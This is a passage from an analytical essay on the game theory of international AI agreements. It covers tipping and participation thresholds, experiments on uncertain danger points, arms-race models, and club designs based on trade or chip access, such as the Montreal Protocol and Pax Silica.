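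The first members of an AI agreement might similarly pay to develop methods of monitoring chips, which later members could adopt cheaply. Heal and Kunreuther also expect fewer industries to move abroad as the number of countries outside a treaty falls. In the earlier free-riding example, by contrast, the remaining outsiders took all the investment that members turned away. Which outcome is more likely for AI depends on whether the outsiders have the electricity, chips and engineers to absorb that investment. If the last few outsiders are small, most of the investment may stay where it is, and each new member would then make joining less costly for the next.

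Scher and colleagues expect that an agreement between the United States and China would draw in nearly all other states, which amounts to claiming that the two form a tipping set. They cite the two countries' political influence and lead in AI, and expect other governments to join as they come to understand the risks. However, they don't model the other states' choices, and they keep economic sanctions in reserve for those that need a stronger incentive. The case of the European Union suggests that influence may not be enough. The EU adopted climate policies and actively recruited others, but the rest of the world did not follow, so Heal and Kunreuther infer that it was at most part of a tipping set.

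### When the agreement has enough members

In a tipping game, every remaining state wants to join once the tipping point has passed. Some agreements instead have a threshold after which no remaining state wants to join. Suppose ten states each hold 10 per cent of the world's compute, and an agreement removes a danger only if it covers at least 85 per cent, so it needs nine members. Every state gains *V* if the danger is removed, whether or not it joins, and each state that joins loses *c*, which is less than *V*.

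If seven or fewer others have joined, a state that joins loses *c* because the agreement still fails. If exactly eight others have joined, it gains *V* − *c* because its membership makes the agreement work. If nine others have joined, it loses *c* because it would have received *V* without joining. The decisions to join are therefore complements up to the threshold and substitutes beyond it. Two outcomes are stable. Either no state joins, or nine join and one free-rides, which is the position every state would prefer.

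A state that trusts the others to join can then have less reason to join itself. It should join only if the chance that exactly eight of the nine others will join is greater than *c*/*V*. If each of them joins independently with the same probability, that chance never exceeds 39 per cent. When each is 99 per cent likely to join, it is only 8 per cent, because the agreement will probably succeed without the remaining state. So if joining costs more than 39 per cent of what success is worth, no state will join based on a guess about the others, and the states have to agree on which nine will join.

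If the agreement had to cover 95 per cent of the world's compute, all ten states would have to join and none could free-ride. Each state would have more reason to join the more confident it was that the others would. But any state could also make the agreement fail by refusing. Even at 85 per cent, a state with more than 15 per cent of the world's compute could block success alone, so whether the largest holders joined would matter more than how many states did.

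### Waiting for enough ratifications

Negotiators can protect early members with a minimum-participation clause, which delays entry into force until enough states have ratified. The table shows what each state gains by ratifying in the ten-state example, without a clause and with a threshold of nine or ten states.

| Other states that have ratified | No clause | Nine required | Ten required |
|---|---|---|---|
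| 0 to 7 | −*c* | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | *V* − *c* | *V* − *c* | 0 |
| 9 | −*c* | −*c* | *V* − *c* |

Under either clause, a state that ratifies too soon no longer bears the burden of an agreement that never works. A state can still regret being the tenth to ratify if the clause requires nine ratifications, but ratifying can never leave a state worse off if the clause requires all ten.

However, a government that gains nothing by ratifying has little reason to do so. When few others have ratified, it gets the same result whether it ratifies now or later, and it may prefer to wait if its parliament is divided or it hopes for concessions. Under the nine-state clause, it has another reason to delay, because nine other states might ratify first and leave it free to stay out.

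A demanding clause may also never be met. Suppose all ten governments want to ratify, but domestic politics independently blocks each of them one time in ten. The treaty would take effect 35 per cent of the time if the clause required all ten, 74 per cent if it required nine and 93 per cent if it required eight. Negotiators eager for a treaty would be tempted to choose eight. But 19 per cent of the time exactly eight could ratify, and they would bear the burdens of an agreement that covered only 80 per cent of compute and left the danger in place. The same could happen if the clause counted countries instead of compute, since states with few chips might bring the treaty into force without the states that have many.

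### Experiments with known and unknown danger points

All these examples assume that governments know how much restraint is enough. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when people don't know this. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in Germany, and divided them into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips that cost €0.10 each and ten that cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a danger point, each member lost €15. Before contributing, each student proposed a group target and pledged an individual amount, but neither was binding.

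When the danger point was 150 chips, an equal share was 15 chips each and cost €6. If the other nine students gave their shares, the tenth could avoid a €15 loss by giving the last one. Twenty groups knew the danger point, but ten of them knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. Eighteen of the 20 avoided the loss, including all ten that were unsure of its size. In each of the two groups that failed, one student had given far less than promised.

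Other groups knew only that the danger point was equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200. Within that range, each extra chip reduced the chance of disaster by one percentage point. An expensive chip cost €1 and was worth €2 to the whole group, but only €0.20 to the person who gave it (€0.15 from the lower risk plus the usual €0.05). The uncertainty had turned a coordination problem into a prisoner's dilemma. Of these 20 groups, 16 made disaster certain, and the other four left its probability at 80 per cent or more. On average, they contributed about half as much as the groups that knew the danger point, although their proposals were higher.

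Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for the amount of uncertainty at which cooperation breaks down. If the danger point lies within a range of *W* chips, one more chip is worth 15/*W* + 0.05 euros to the person who gives it. That covers the €1 cost only if *W* is no more than about 15.8. The experiment had ten groups of ten for each range:

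| Danger point | Groups that removed all risk | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The first and last rows match the 2012 results and appear to come from the same groups, so only the three middle rows are new evidence. With a range of 145 to 155, the six groups that did not remove all the risk still had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. Widening the range by five chips on each side made disaster certain in every group. The players were students with a few euros at stake who could only exchange numbers, whereas governments can negotiate for longer and in more detail. Still, the results changed where the theory predicted, and people broke their pledges much more often once they had a reason to.

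*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which reviews these experiments, reports that groups still cooperate more when they face an uncertain danger threshold than when they face none.

### AI's unknown danger point

Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge when they propose their limits. That amount also falls as algorithms improve, because a training run of any given size produces a more capable system. Governments that agreed to stay just below it would be in the same position as the groups with the widest range. Each could tell itself that slightly more training would add only slightly to the risk.

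In the model behind the experiments, higher stakes make cooperation easier: the range of uncertainty it can survive grows in proportion to the potential loss. If each player had stood to lose €95 instead of €15, the model would have predicted success even with a range of 100 to 200. A government that believed the danger included human extinction might therefore hold back despite great uncertainty, while one that expected a serious but recoverable accident might not. Disagreement about how bad the outcome could be may matter as much as disagreement about where the danger begins.

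Contributions in the experiments added up, whereas a single AI developer might cross the danger point alone. Suppose each state chooses how large a system to train, and a catastrophe follows if the largest one exceeds some unknown size. If the possible loss is great enough, no state will want to train a larger system than anyone else has. But a state that trains a smaller one gives up capability without making anyone safer, because the risk depends on the largest system. States would then match the size of the leader's system, and would scale back only if they all did so together.

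A treaty can replace the unknown danger point with a definite number, such as Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 FLOP. States can then coordinate on that limit, but they would lack the fear that kept groups at 150 chips, because a training run slightly over the limit would probably cause no disaster. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when the danger point is very uncertain, states need some other deterrent, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer.

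States may not choose such terms even when they are available. Barrett and Dannenberg (2015), in *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, let groups of five students vote on which of two games to play. One was a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone benefited from each contribution. The other was a tipping game in which only contributors benefited, so contributing left a player better off once enough others contributed. Full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma paid each player 10 tokens a round. When the tipping game could also pay 10, all 20 groups had chosen it by the second vote. When it could pay only 8, all 20 groups began with the prisoner's dilemma and ten never left it, although contributions in that game fell from 62 per cent in the first round to 5 per cent in the last. In every group that tried the tipping game, all members eventually contributed. The groups that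 had cooperated best in the prisoner's dilemma were the least likely to switch. Partial success with voluntary restraint in AI could therefore make governments slower to adopt terms that would sustain restraint.

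## The view that rivals race whatever others do

An agreement can tip towards full membership only if the leading states would rather hold back together than race alone. Supporters of the racing view think these states would rather race, however many others join, so most of the world could join an agreement without the leading states following.

### Why a leading state might refuse

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early case for this view in 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he compares superintelligence to the technology that decided the 1991 Gulf War. A US-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent researchers to fit a century of military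 progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. He thinks such a lead could let a country disarm a nuclear power by tracking its submarines and mobile launchers and shooting down any remaining missiles.

Aschenbrenner also believes that superintelligence could be catastrophic, but he calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that governments that understood the technology well enough to fear it would also see that falling a few months behind could leave them behind for good. A state could also break out of an agreement too easily, by using AI to speed up AI research until it had a decisive lead. He wants the United States and its allies to build a lead of years, not months, and to use some of it for safety, perhaps by pausing for six months at a critical moment. Once ahead, they could set the terms of an agreement, offering other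 countries help with peaceful uses in return for accepting limits, as with nuclear technology.

In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, an article for the national security site Lawfare, McBride and Thierer (2025) also oppose binding limits, but they consider the danger much smaller than Aschenbrenner does. They argue that states cheat when their security or prosperity is threatened, that no safety agreement will bind illiberal governments, and that rivals would use any American restraint to catch up with or overtake the United States. As evidence, they cite China's refusal to sign even a non-binding text on military AI. This supports the claim that China would stay out of a treaty, but not that it would join and cheat, since a government planning to cheat has little reason to refuse to sign. Proof that advanced AI was very dangerous would weaken their case more than Aschenbrenner's, because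 he already accepts the danger.

US officials have also rejected binding global rules. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said that the Trump administration "totally" rejects global governance of AI. He argued that bureaucracy and central control would hold back AI adoption. That objection would apply even if every other state had joined. According to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), the White House wants to shape global norms through technological superiority but sees "potential benefits" in working with other countries on some issues, which leaves room for light agreements.

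Even a state that wanted mutual restraint would have to worry about enforcement, since no court can compel a great power to keep its word. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian systems are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need access to both military and commercial secrets. Sarah Kreps adds that a slower race could prolong the period in which neither side knows what the other can do, making miscalculation more likely. But Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself dangerous because it leads competitors to cut corners on safety.

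### How restraint can enlarge the prize

When one state holds back, racing may become more profitable for the others. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, gives an example in which two countries decide whether to build nuclear weapons. Building costs 1, and a country that builds alone can take 2 from the other. A country that holds back is then 1 worse off than if it had built, whatever its rival does.

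With more countries, that loss can grow as more of the others hold back. Suppose five countries each choose whether to build weapons, and those that build them take 2 from each country that does not and split the total equally.

| Others holding back | Payoff from building | Payoff from holding back | Gain from holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −2 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 0.33 | −2 | −2.33 |
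| 3 | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| 4 | 7 | 0 | −7 |

If four of the five states joined an agreement, the fifth would have seven times as much incentive to stay out as it had at the start. The decisions are strategic substitutes, as they often are with free riding, but here the outsider gains at the members' expense instead of enjoying the safety they provide.

A country's restraint increases what its rivals can gain by building weapons only if it would otherwise have built them itself. Similarly, middle powers with no prospect of developing superintelligence would not change the incentives of the United States or China by giving up the attempt, even if a hundred of them joined a treaty.

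### A model with a prize and a shared danger

The weapons example leaves out any danger to the country that builds the weapons. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, includes such a danger in its model of a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper defines AGI as AI that can replace human thought on most or all tasks of economic or military importance.

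Two countries choose at the same time whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by giving less attention to risk. The first to develop it receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which covers the harm from misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

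Accelerating raises a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − *x*, whatever its rival does, so the expected prize for accelerating is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If the rival is already accelerating, the country can gain this without adding to the danger. If the rival is holding back, accelerating also brings a loss of *c*. The gain from restraint is therefore −(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) if the rival accelerates and *c* − (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) if it holds back.

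Because *c* is positive, the decisions are always strategic complements in this model. But when states choose only once, mutual restraint is stable only if *c* is larger than the expected prize. The table uses invented values of *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, which make the expected prize 2.

| | *c* = 1 | *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff if both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| Payoff from accelerating alone | 7 | 5 |
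| Payoff from holding back alone | 3 | 1 |
| Payoff if both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| Gain from restraint if the rival accelerates | −2 | −2 |
| Gain from restraint if the rival holds back | −1 | 1 |

When the cost is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When it is 3, they are in an assurance game, and each should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

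These payoffs reflect governments' beliefs, which the model assumes are the same. If one government instead put the cost at 3 and the other at 1, the less worried government would accelerate whatever its rival did, and the more worried one, expecting this, would accelerate too. Persuading only one of them of the danger would therefore not prevent a race. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation needs a shared assessment of the risks and a way to check what the other side is doing.

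Even a shared assessment might not help if governments came to see both the danger and the prize as larger, as Aschenbrenner expects. If the danger rose from 1 to 2 and the expected prize from 2 to 4, a country would lose 4 by holding back while its rival accelerated and 2 by holding back while its rival did the same. Both losses would be twice as large as before, and the countries would still be in a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues leave such links between danger and reward to future work.

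They also assume that a second racer adds no danger. If the second racer added more danger than the first, as in Gan's original example, the decisions would be substitutes instead.

### When the race lasts for years

In a second version of the model, the countries choose again in each round, with a fixed probability *p* that AGI does not arrive in that round. Until it arrives, they also earn returns from ordinary progress in AI. Each earns *C* per round if both hold back and *D* if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it earns *F* and the other earns *E*.

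If the countries must keep to the pace they first choose, mutual restraint is stable when (1 − *p*) × (expected prize − *c*) is less than *p*(*C* − *F*). Here *p* is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, *c* is the cost, and *C* and *F* are what a country earns per round from holding back together and from accelerating alone. With an expected prize of 2, a cost of 1 and a 10 per cent chance of AGI in each round, a country must earn at least 0.11 more per round from holding back together than from accelerating alone. If the chance of AGI is 50 per cent, it must earn at least 1 more.

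Abraham and colleagues infer that cooperation is easier when AGI is less likely to arrive in any given round, but this holds only if slower development earns more in the meantime. A state that accelerates alone might instead earn 0.2 more per round, for example by selling better products. With a cost of 3, mutual restraint would then be stable if the chance of AGI in each round were 50 per cent, but not if it were 10 per cent, because at the lower chance the extra earnings would have longer to build up.

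Countries may do better if they can respond to one another. Abraham and colleagues consider a "grim trigger" strategy, in which both hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. If the interim returns are all equal, a country that cheats gains only one round's head start but brings on the full cost. With an expected prize of 2 and a cost of 1, cheating isn't worthwhile as long as the chance of AGI in that round is below 50 per cent. The countries can therefore cooperate even though a one-off choice would be a prisoner's dilemma.

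A round in this calculation lasts as long as the rival takes to notice the cheating and respond, so good monitoring would make cheating less attractive. Aschenbrenner fears a breakout, which in this model would mean a state gaining a decisive lead within a single round. The model may also understate the temptation to cheat, since it assumes that accelerating affects who gets AGI first but not how soon it arrives.

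*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), another RAND paper, finds that repeated play strengthens the incentives to compete. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging the other. Adding "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes has the same effect as repetition. The two papers' results on repetition could both be right. The threat of later punishment deters a state that expects to remain vulnerable, but it has little effect on one that expects a new weapon or a first strike to leave its rival unable to respond.

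Root finds that cooperation may become possible once the model includes risks that accumulate, such as misuse, proliferation and AI that does not do what its makers intend. In Abraham and colleagues' model, acceleration harms countries only once, when AGI arrives. If each year of racing carried a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance over ten years would be about 40 per cent, and a government that accepted the risk for one year might not accept it for ten. But the cooperation Root describes would support non-proliferation, so two rivals might work together to keep others from getting dangerous systems while continuing to race each other.

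### Caring about the lead itself

Governments may want to stay ahead of a rival as well as do well themselves. Suppose a country subtracts a fraction *w* of its rival's payoff from its own. In the example with a cost of 3, holding back when the rival does too is then worth 6 − 6*w*, and accelerating alone is worth 5 − *w*. Restraint is the better choice only if *w* is below 0.2. If *w* were 0.25, the country would therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma instead of an assurance game.

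If *w* were 1, the country would care only about the gap between itself and its rival. It would lose 4 by holding back, whatever its rival did, and the size of *c* would make no difference, because a disaster that harmed both equally would leave the gap unchanged. This is a serious obstacle to agreements about recoverable accidents. The argument is much less convincing when the danger is extinction, since few governments would accept their own destruction just because a rival would be destroyed too.

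Concern about relative position also makes it hard to agree on terms. A uniform limit on training would stop the leader while the follower caught up, which is what McBride and Thierer fear. Freezing each country at its current level would preserve the lead, but the follower would have good reason to refuse. With three or more strong competitors, though, concern about position could make a deal more attractive, because two leaders that spent heavily on sabotaging each other might fall behind a third.

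### Would coming first be decisive?

The prize for racing is large only if coming first is worth much more than coming second. In the example with a cost of 1, reducing that difference from 8 to 3 would lower the expected prize from 2 to 0.75 and make mutual restraint stable.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that coming first would bring a decisive advantage. AI may improve so gradually that no state gets far enough ahead to dominate the others. Catching up may also be easier than advancing, partly because followers can train their systems on the leader's outputs. They could even steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate AI companies' security at two or three on a five-level scale, where five means protection against the most determined attacks by well-resourced states. Aschenbrenner also thought that China could easily steal American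 models, but concluded that laboratories should tighten their security and keep racing.

A rapid cycle of AI improving AI could give the leader a large advantage before rivals caught up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the cycle would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its systems, and so have no advantage to use. They add that rivals could sabotage or bomb its data centres. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* questions how credible such threats are, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. It also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify war. If these doubts are right, a leader has less to fear from its rivals, which strengthens the case for racing.

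James Fearon, writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, argues that even a large lead in AGI would not let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker could never test such a complex operation under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, unpredictable movements and systems cut off from outside networks. Even with overwhelming economic and conventional military superiority, the attacker could not safely invade. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that governments act on what they believe about the technology. A state that wrongly thought its rival was about to gain the ability to disarm it might still attack, or race to gain that ability first.

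### Would the rival race anyway?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a state gets 4 by racing alone and 0 by holding back alone. They lower the payoff from a mutual race to 1 to reflect its dangers, and the payoff from racing alone to 3 because the lead may not be decisive. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing is still never worse than holding back. It gives the same payoff if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. They caution that only the order of the payoffs matters, but this result follows from the order alone.

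Their case for restraint therefore depends on a state's ability to influence its rival. With their numbers, if the rival would certainly race against a state that raced, a state does better by holding back as long as the chance that the rival also holds back is above one-third. If the rival would hold back 30 per cent of the time even against a state that raced, that chance would have to be above 53 per cent.

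Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that the world was not yet in a race to AGI, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers were releasing many advanced models openly. They also cited work that found no public evidence that China was pursuing such a race. They warned that an American race could provoke the Chinese one its supporters feared. They took no position on what a state should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless, because they considered such certainty unrealistic.

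## The view that excluding outsiders makes states join

A state that stays out of an AI agreement usually keeps its trade, its access to chips and its customers, and still benefits from whatever safety the members provide. On the club view, members can change this by sharing something valuable only with each other. If each new member adds to what outsiders miss, the gain from joining can grow as membership rises, even where free riding would otherwise make it shrink. How negotiators write the agreement would then partly determine whether decisions to join are complements, where one state's joining gives others more reason to join, or substitutes, where it gives them less.

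*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) gives four conditions for a successful club: members share a good, each gains more than it contributes, they can exclude or penalise outsiders at little loss to themselves, and no member wants to leave. Since members cannot exclude outsiders from the benefits of a lower risk of catastrophe, an AI club would have to tie its safety obligations to something else that they control.

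### How exclusion can reverse the incentive

Suppose there are ten identical states. The first to join an agreement gains 1, and each later one gains 0.5 less than the one before, so two states join and a third would gain nothing. Now suppose each member also withholds something worth 1 to every outsider. Members might lose nothing by withholding it, or it might be trade that both sides value equally, in which case each member loses 1 for each state still outside.

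| Other states in | Gain from joining, no exclusion | Gain if exclusion costs members nothing | Gain if a ban costs both sides equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −8 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | −5 |
| 4 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| 6 | −2 | 4 | 1 |
| 9 | −3.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

If excluding outsiders doesn't hurt members, all ten states join, because each new member gives outsiders 0.5 through its restraint but takes away 1 by excluding them. If a trade ban hurts both sides, each state that joins still makes joining more attractive to the others. But a lone member would lose nine trading partners, so no state wants to join until six others have.

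Scott Barrett analysed this effect in a 1997 article on trade sanctions. He later wrote in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that sanctions can turn joining a treaty into a coordination problem, even though the problem the treaty addresses is still a prisoner's dilemma. In the example, a minimum-participation clause requiring seven ratifications would protect the early members.

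The threat must also be credible, meaning that members would carry it out. If nine states have joined and the tenth refuses, each member loses 1 by banning trade with it, and they may prefer to let it stay out. Barrett argues that this makes cooperation hardest in many of the cases where it would achieve most. Free riding is then so tempting that only a severe penalty would deter it, and severe penalties tend to cause large losses for the states that impose them. If the threat is credible and large enough, however, members never have to carry it out.

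### Tariffs that benefit the members

Nordhaus avoids the credibility problem by using a small tariff as the penalty. Members of his climate club charge the same tariff on everything they import from outsiders. Economists estimate that a small tariff benefits the country that charges it, partly at the expense of foreign sellers, so members have no reason not to charge it. To avoid the tariff, a country must join the club and make its polluters pay at least an agreed price for each ton of carbon dioxide.

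His model divides the world into 15 regions and tests four carbon prices with tariffs from 0 to 10 per cent. Some of the results are:

| Carbon price per ton | Tariff on outsiders | Regions that join |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0% | None |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 2% or more | All 15 |
| $50 | 2% | About 3, with no stable membership |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4, with no stable membership |

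A climate club that demands more of its members can achieve less. At medium tariffs, the world's average carbon price is lower when the club requires a price of $100 a ton than when it requires $50, because most regions would rather pay the tariff than join. With few members left to charge the tariff, staying out becomes even cheaper. A large country that suffers a tenth of the world's climate damage would, on its own, charge its polluters $2.50 a ton if total damage were $25 a ton, and $10 if it were $100. Joining the club would raise those prices to $25 and $100. The cost of cutting emissions rises steeply between those two levels, but the tariff for staying out is the same. An AI club could face a similar problem, because a penalty large enough to make states accept safety testing might be far too small to make them halt frontier training.

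The regions least likely to join are those where cutting emissions is expensive and trade matters little. Canada joins in 88 per cent of the cases with a tariff, the United States in 70 per cent, China in 63 per cent and South Africa in 45 per cent. By analogy, states with large AI programmes and little need for foreign technology would be the hardest to bring into an AI club, and their membership would matter most.

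In one of Nordhaus's examples, the United States is deciding whether to join a club with a carbon price of $25 that the other high-income countries have already joined. It would be $8.2 billion a year better off outside if the club had no tariff, but $44.1 billion better off inside with a tariff of 4 per cent. Of this $52.3 billion change, $15.6 billion comes from escaping the tariff and $36.7 billion from charging it to the countries that remain outside.

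A member gains less from the tariff as more countries join, because there are fewer outsiders left to charge. At a tariff of 2 per cent, the United States gains $23 billion a year as the only member and loses $10 billion as the only outsider, so the tariff gives it more reason to join when no one else has than when everyone else has. Across all 15 regions, the gains from being the only member total $98 billion and the losses from being the only outsider total $102 billion, so the overall incentive is about the same in both cases. The tariff therefore overcomes free riding mainly by raising the gain from joining, without making that gain depend much more on how many others have joined.

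This depends on outsiders not retaliating. If outsiders retaliated, the first country to join would face tariffs from the whole world, and states would want to wait for others, as they do when a ban hurts both sides. Nordhaus proposes amending trade law to permit the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation, though he warns that tying climate policy to trade could endanger the open trading system. He leaves out the possibility of a catastrophic threshold, which would be central to many AI agreements.

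Later research on sanctions is less encouraging. *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) models two groups of countries that differ in fuel demand and in the damage they suffer. The threat of an embargo sometimes stabilised an agreement that would otherwise have failed, but in other cases was unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive. *Trade sanctions in international environmental policy* points out that sanctions make it cheaper for a country to act alone, which can hinder cooperation.

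A club could also have lighter requirements for some members. Iverson (2024) extends the climate club to two tiers. Countries in the outer tier must set a carbon price at a fixed fraction of the inner tier's average, or face tariffs. This gives inner-tier countries more reason to cut their own emissions, because the outer tier must then cut more too. In the model, the United States and the European Union form a stable inner tier, and the world achieves about a third of the efficient cut in emissions, four and a half times what countries would achieve without coordination. An AI agreement could similarly set strict limits for states with frontier laboratories and lighter ones for the rest, although a fraction of a training limit is harder to define than a fraction of a price.

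### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol is the best-known treaty that restricts trade with outsiders. The original text of *Article 4*, on the United Nations Environment Programme's website, required members to ban imports from non-members of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controlled within a year of the treaty taking effect. Members also had to discourage exports of the technology for making these chemicals and stop offering new subsidies or aid that would help outsiders produce them. The treaty provided for a later ban on imports of products containing the chemicals, and for a study of whether to restrict products made with the chemicals but not containing them.

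Members later tightened these rules. The amended text that UNEP publishes bans all members, as of January 1993, from exporting the original chemicals to non-members. It also treats a state that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical as a non-member for that chemical. So each time members added a chemical, states that had already joined had to decide whether to accept the new controls, with a separate penalty for not accepting them.

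Membership grew quickly, as the ratification dates in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer* show:

| End of year | Members, including the European Community | Trade rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 30 | Treaty takes effect the next day |
| 1989 | 52 | Import ban begins the next day |
| 1990 | 66 | |
| 1991 | 75 | |
| 1992 | 98 | Export ban begins the next day |
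| 1993 | 132 | |

The last figure includes Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia, which had ceased to exist. Fifty-seven members joined in 1992 and 1993, compared with 23 in the previous two years. South Korea and India were among those that joined in the year before the export ban. One would expect this pattern if states joined to keep their supplies, but rich members had also begun to pay for poorer ones to comply, and some of the new members were newly independent states. The dates alone cannot show how much each cause contributed.

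The United States, Japan, the Soviet Union and most of Western Europe had all ratified the Montreal Protocol by the end of 1988, before its import ban began. The trade rules may have helped persuade them to join, but the protocol did not have to start with a small membership and grow before its trade threats became serious.

According to Barrett, the threat was credible mainly because members worried about leakage, the movement of production of the chemicals to countries outside the treaty. A member that refused to buy from those countries protected its industry and kept its cuts from being offset elsewhere. Losing investment to non-members would usually be a reason to stay out of an agreement, but here it gave members a reason to punish states that stayed out.

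The treaty also let an outsider keep trading if a meeting of the members found that it was complying fully with the controls and had submitted data to prove it. A state with a political objection to membership could therefore avoid the penalty without joining. An AI agreement with the same exemption could let members keep exporting chips to a state that accepted inspections but refused to sign.

### What an AI club could withhold

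*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes a club based on market access. An international body would certify jurisdictions that met agreed oversight standards, and participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified jurisdictions. Certification would cover whole jurisdictions rather than individual companies, so one badly regulated developer could put market access at risk for every exporter in its country.

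With this design, each new member does increase the export sales a state risks by staying out, because each brings its own customers. An exporter might ignore a club that bought a tenth of its goods but could hardly ignore one that bought four-fifths. However, it is difficult to work out which goods depend on AI, because a company could use AI to design almost anything it sells. Barrett thought it virtually impossible to calculate the emissions behind every traded product, and members of the Montreal Protocol never restricted goods made with the controlled chemicals but not containing them. Members could avoid this problem by restricting only AI services, requiring developers to be certified before selling access to their models in members' markets. This would be easier to enforce, but it would put little pressure on a state that wanted AI mainly for its army or its own citizens.

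Other proposals withhold chips from outsiders. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a Secure Chips Agreement that borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An International AI Agency would check how each country regulates frontier AI, and only countries that met its standards could import the most advanced chips. At home, governments could likewise let only companies that accept oversight accumulate large numbers of chips. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the coalition would control exports of AI chips and the inputs needed to make them, and could attract other states by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

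Withholding chips from outsiders gives them a reason to join and also reduces the danger directly. A state that cannot get advanced chips will find it harder to train a dangerous system, so it has less to gain by racing. A climate club's tariff, by contrast, makes an outsider poorer but leaves it able to go on polluting.

The number of members matters less for chips than for markets. Belfield notes that only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in the AI supply chain. Once the states where those companies operate have joined, an outsider has already lost most of what the club can deny it. Another member without a chip industry barely adds to that loss, although it may close a way round the controls. The United States tried to close one such route on 15 November 2026, when it issued a rule meant to stop companies based in China and other countries of concern from getting access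 to advanced American chips through data centres in third countries (Tseng 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*).

Chips also make an awkward reward, because they are the equipment a member would need to break the agreement. A member that withdrew would lose future supplies but keep the chips it had already imported. Stricter limits on training also make chips less useful to members that comply, although Scher and colleagues' treaty would still let them use chips to run existing AI systems. Belfield also assumes that AI progress will continue to depend on very large amounts of compute. If better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, allowed states to build dangerous systems without a large stock of the best chips, the club's offer of chips and its threat to withhold them would both have less influence.

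### Pax Silica

The nearest thing to a chip club today is Pax Silica, a US-led group of states that cooperate on the supply chain for AI, including semiconductors, critical minerals and energy. Its aim is security of supply rather than AI safety, and its members have made no commitment to limit or test AI systems. It therefore shows how such a club might form, but not whether one can make states accept such commitments.

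The group began with a summit in Washington in December 2025. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel signed the founding declaration with the United States. KBS World's *Pax Silica* also lists the United Kingdom as a founding signatory, and reports that the United Arab Emirates and the Netherlands attended without signing. The Emirates, India and Qatar have since joined.

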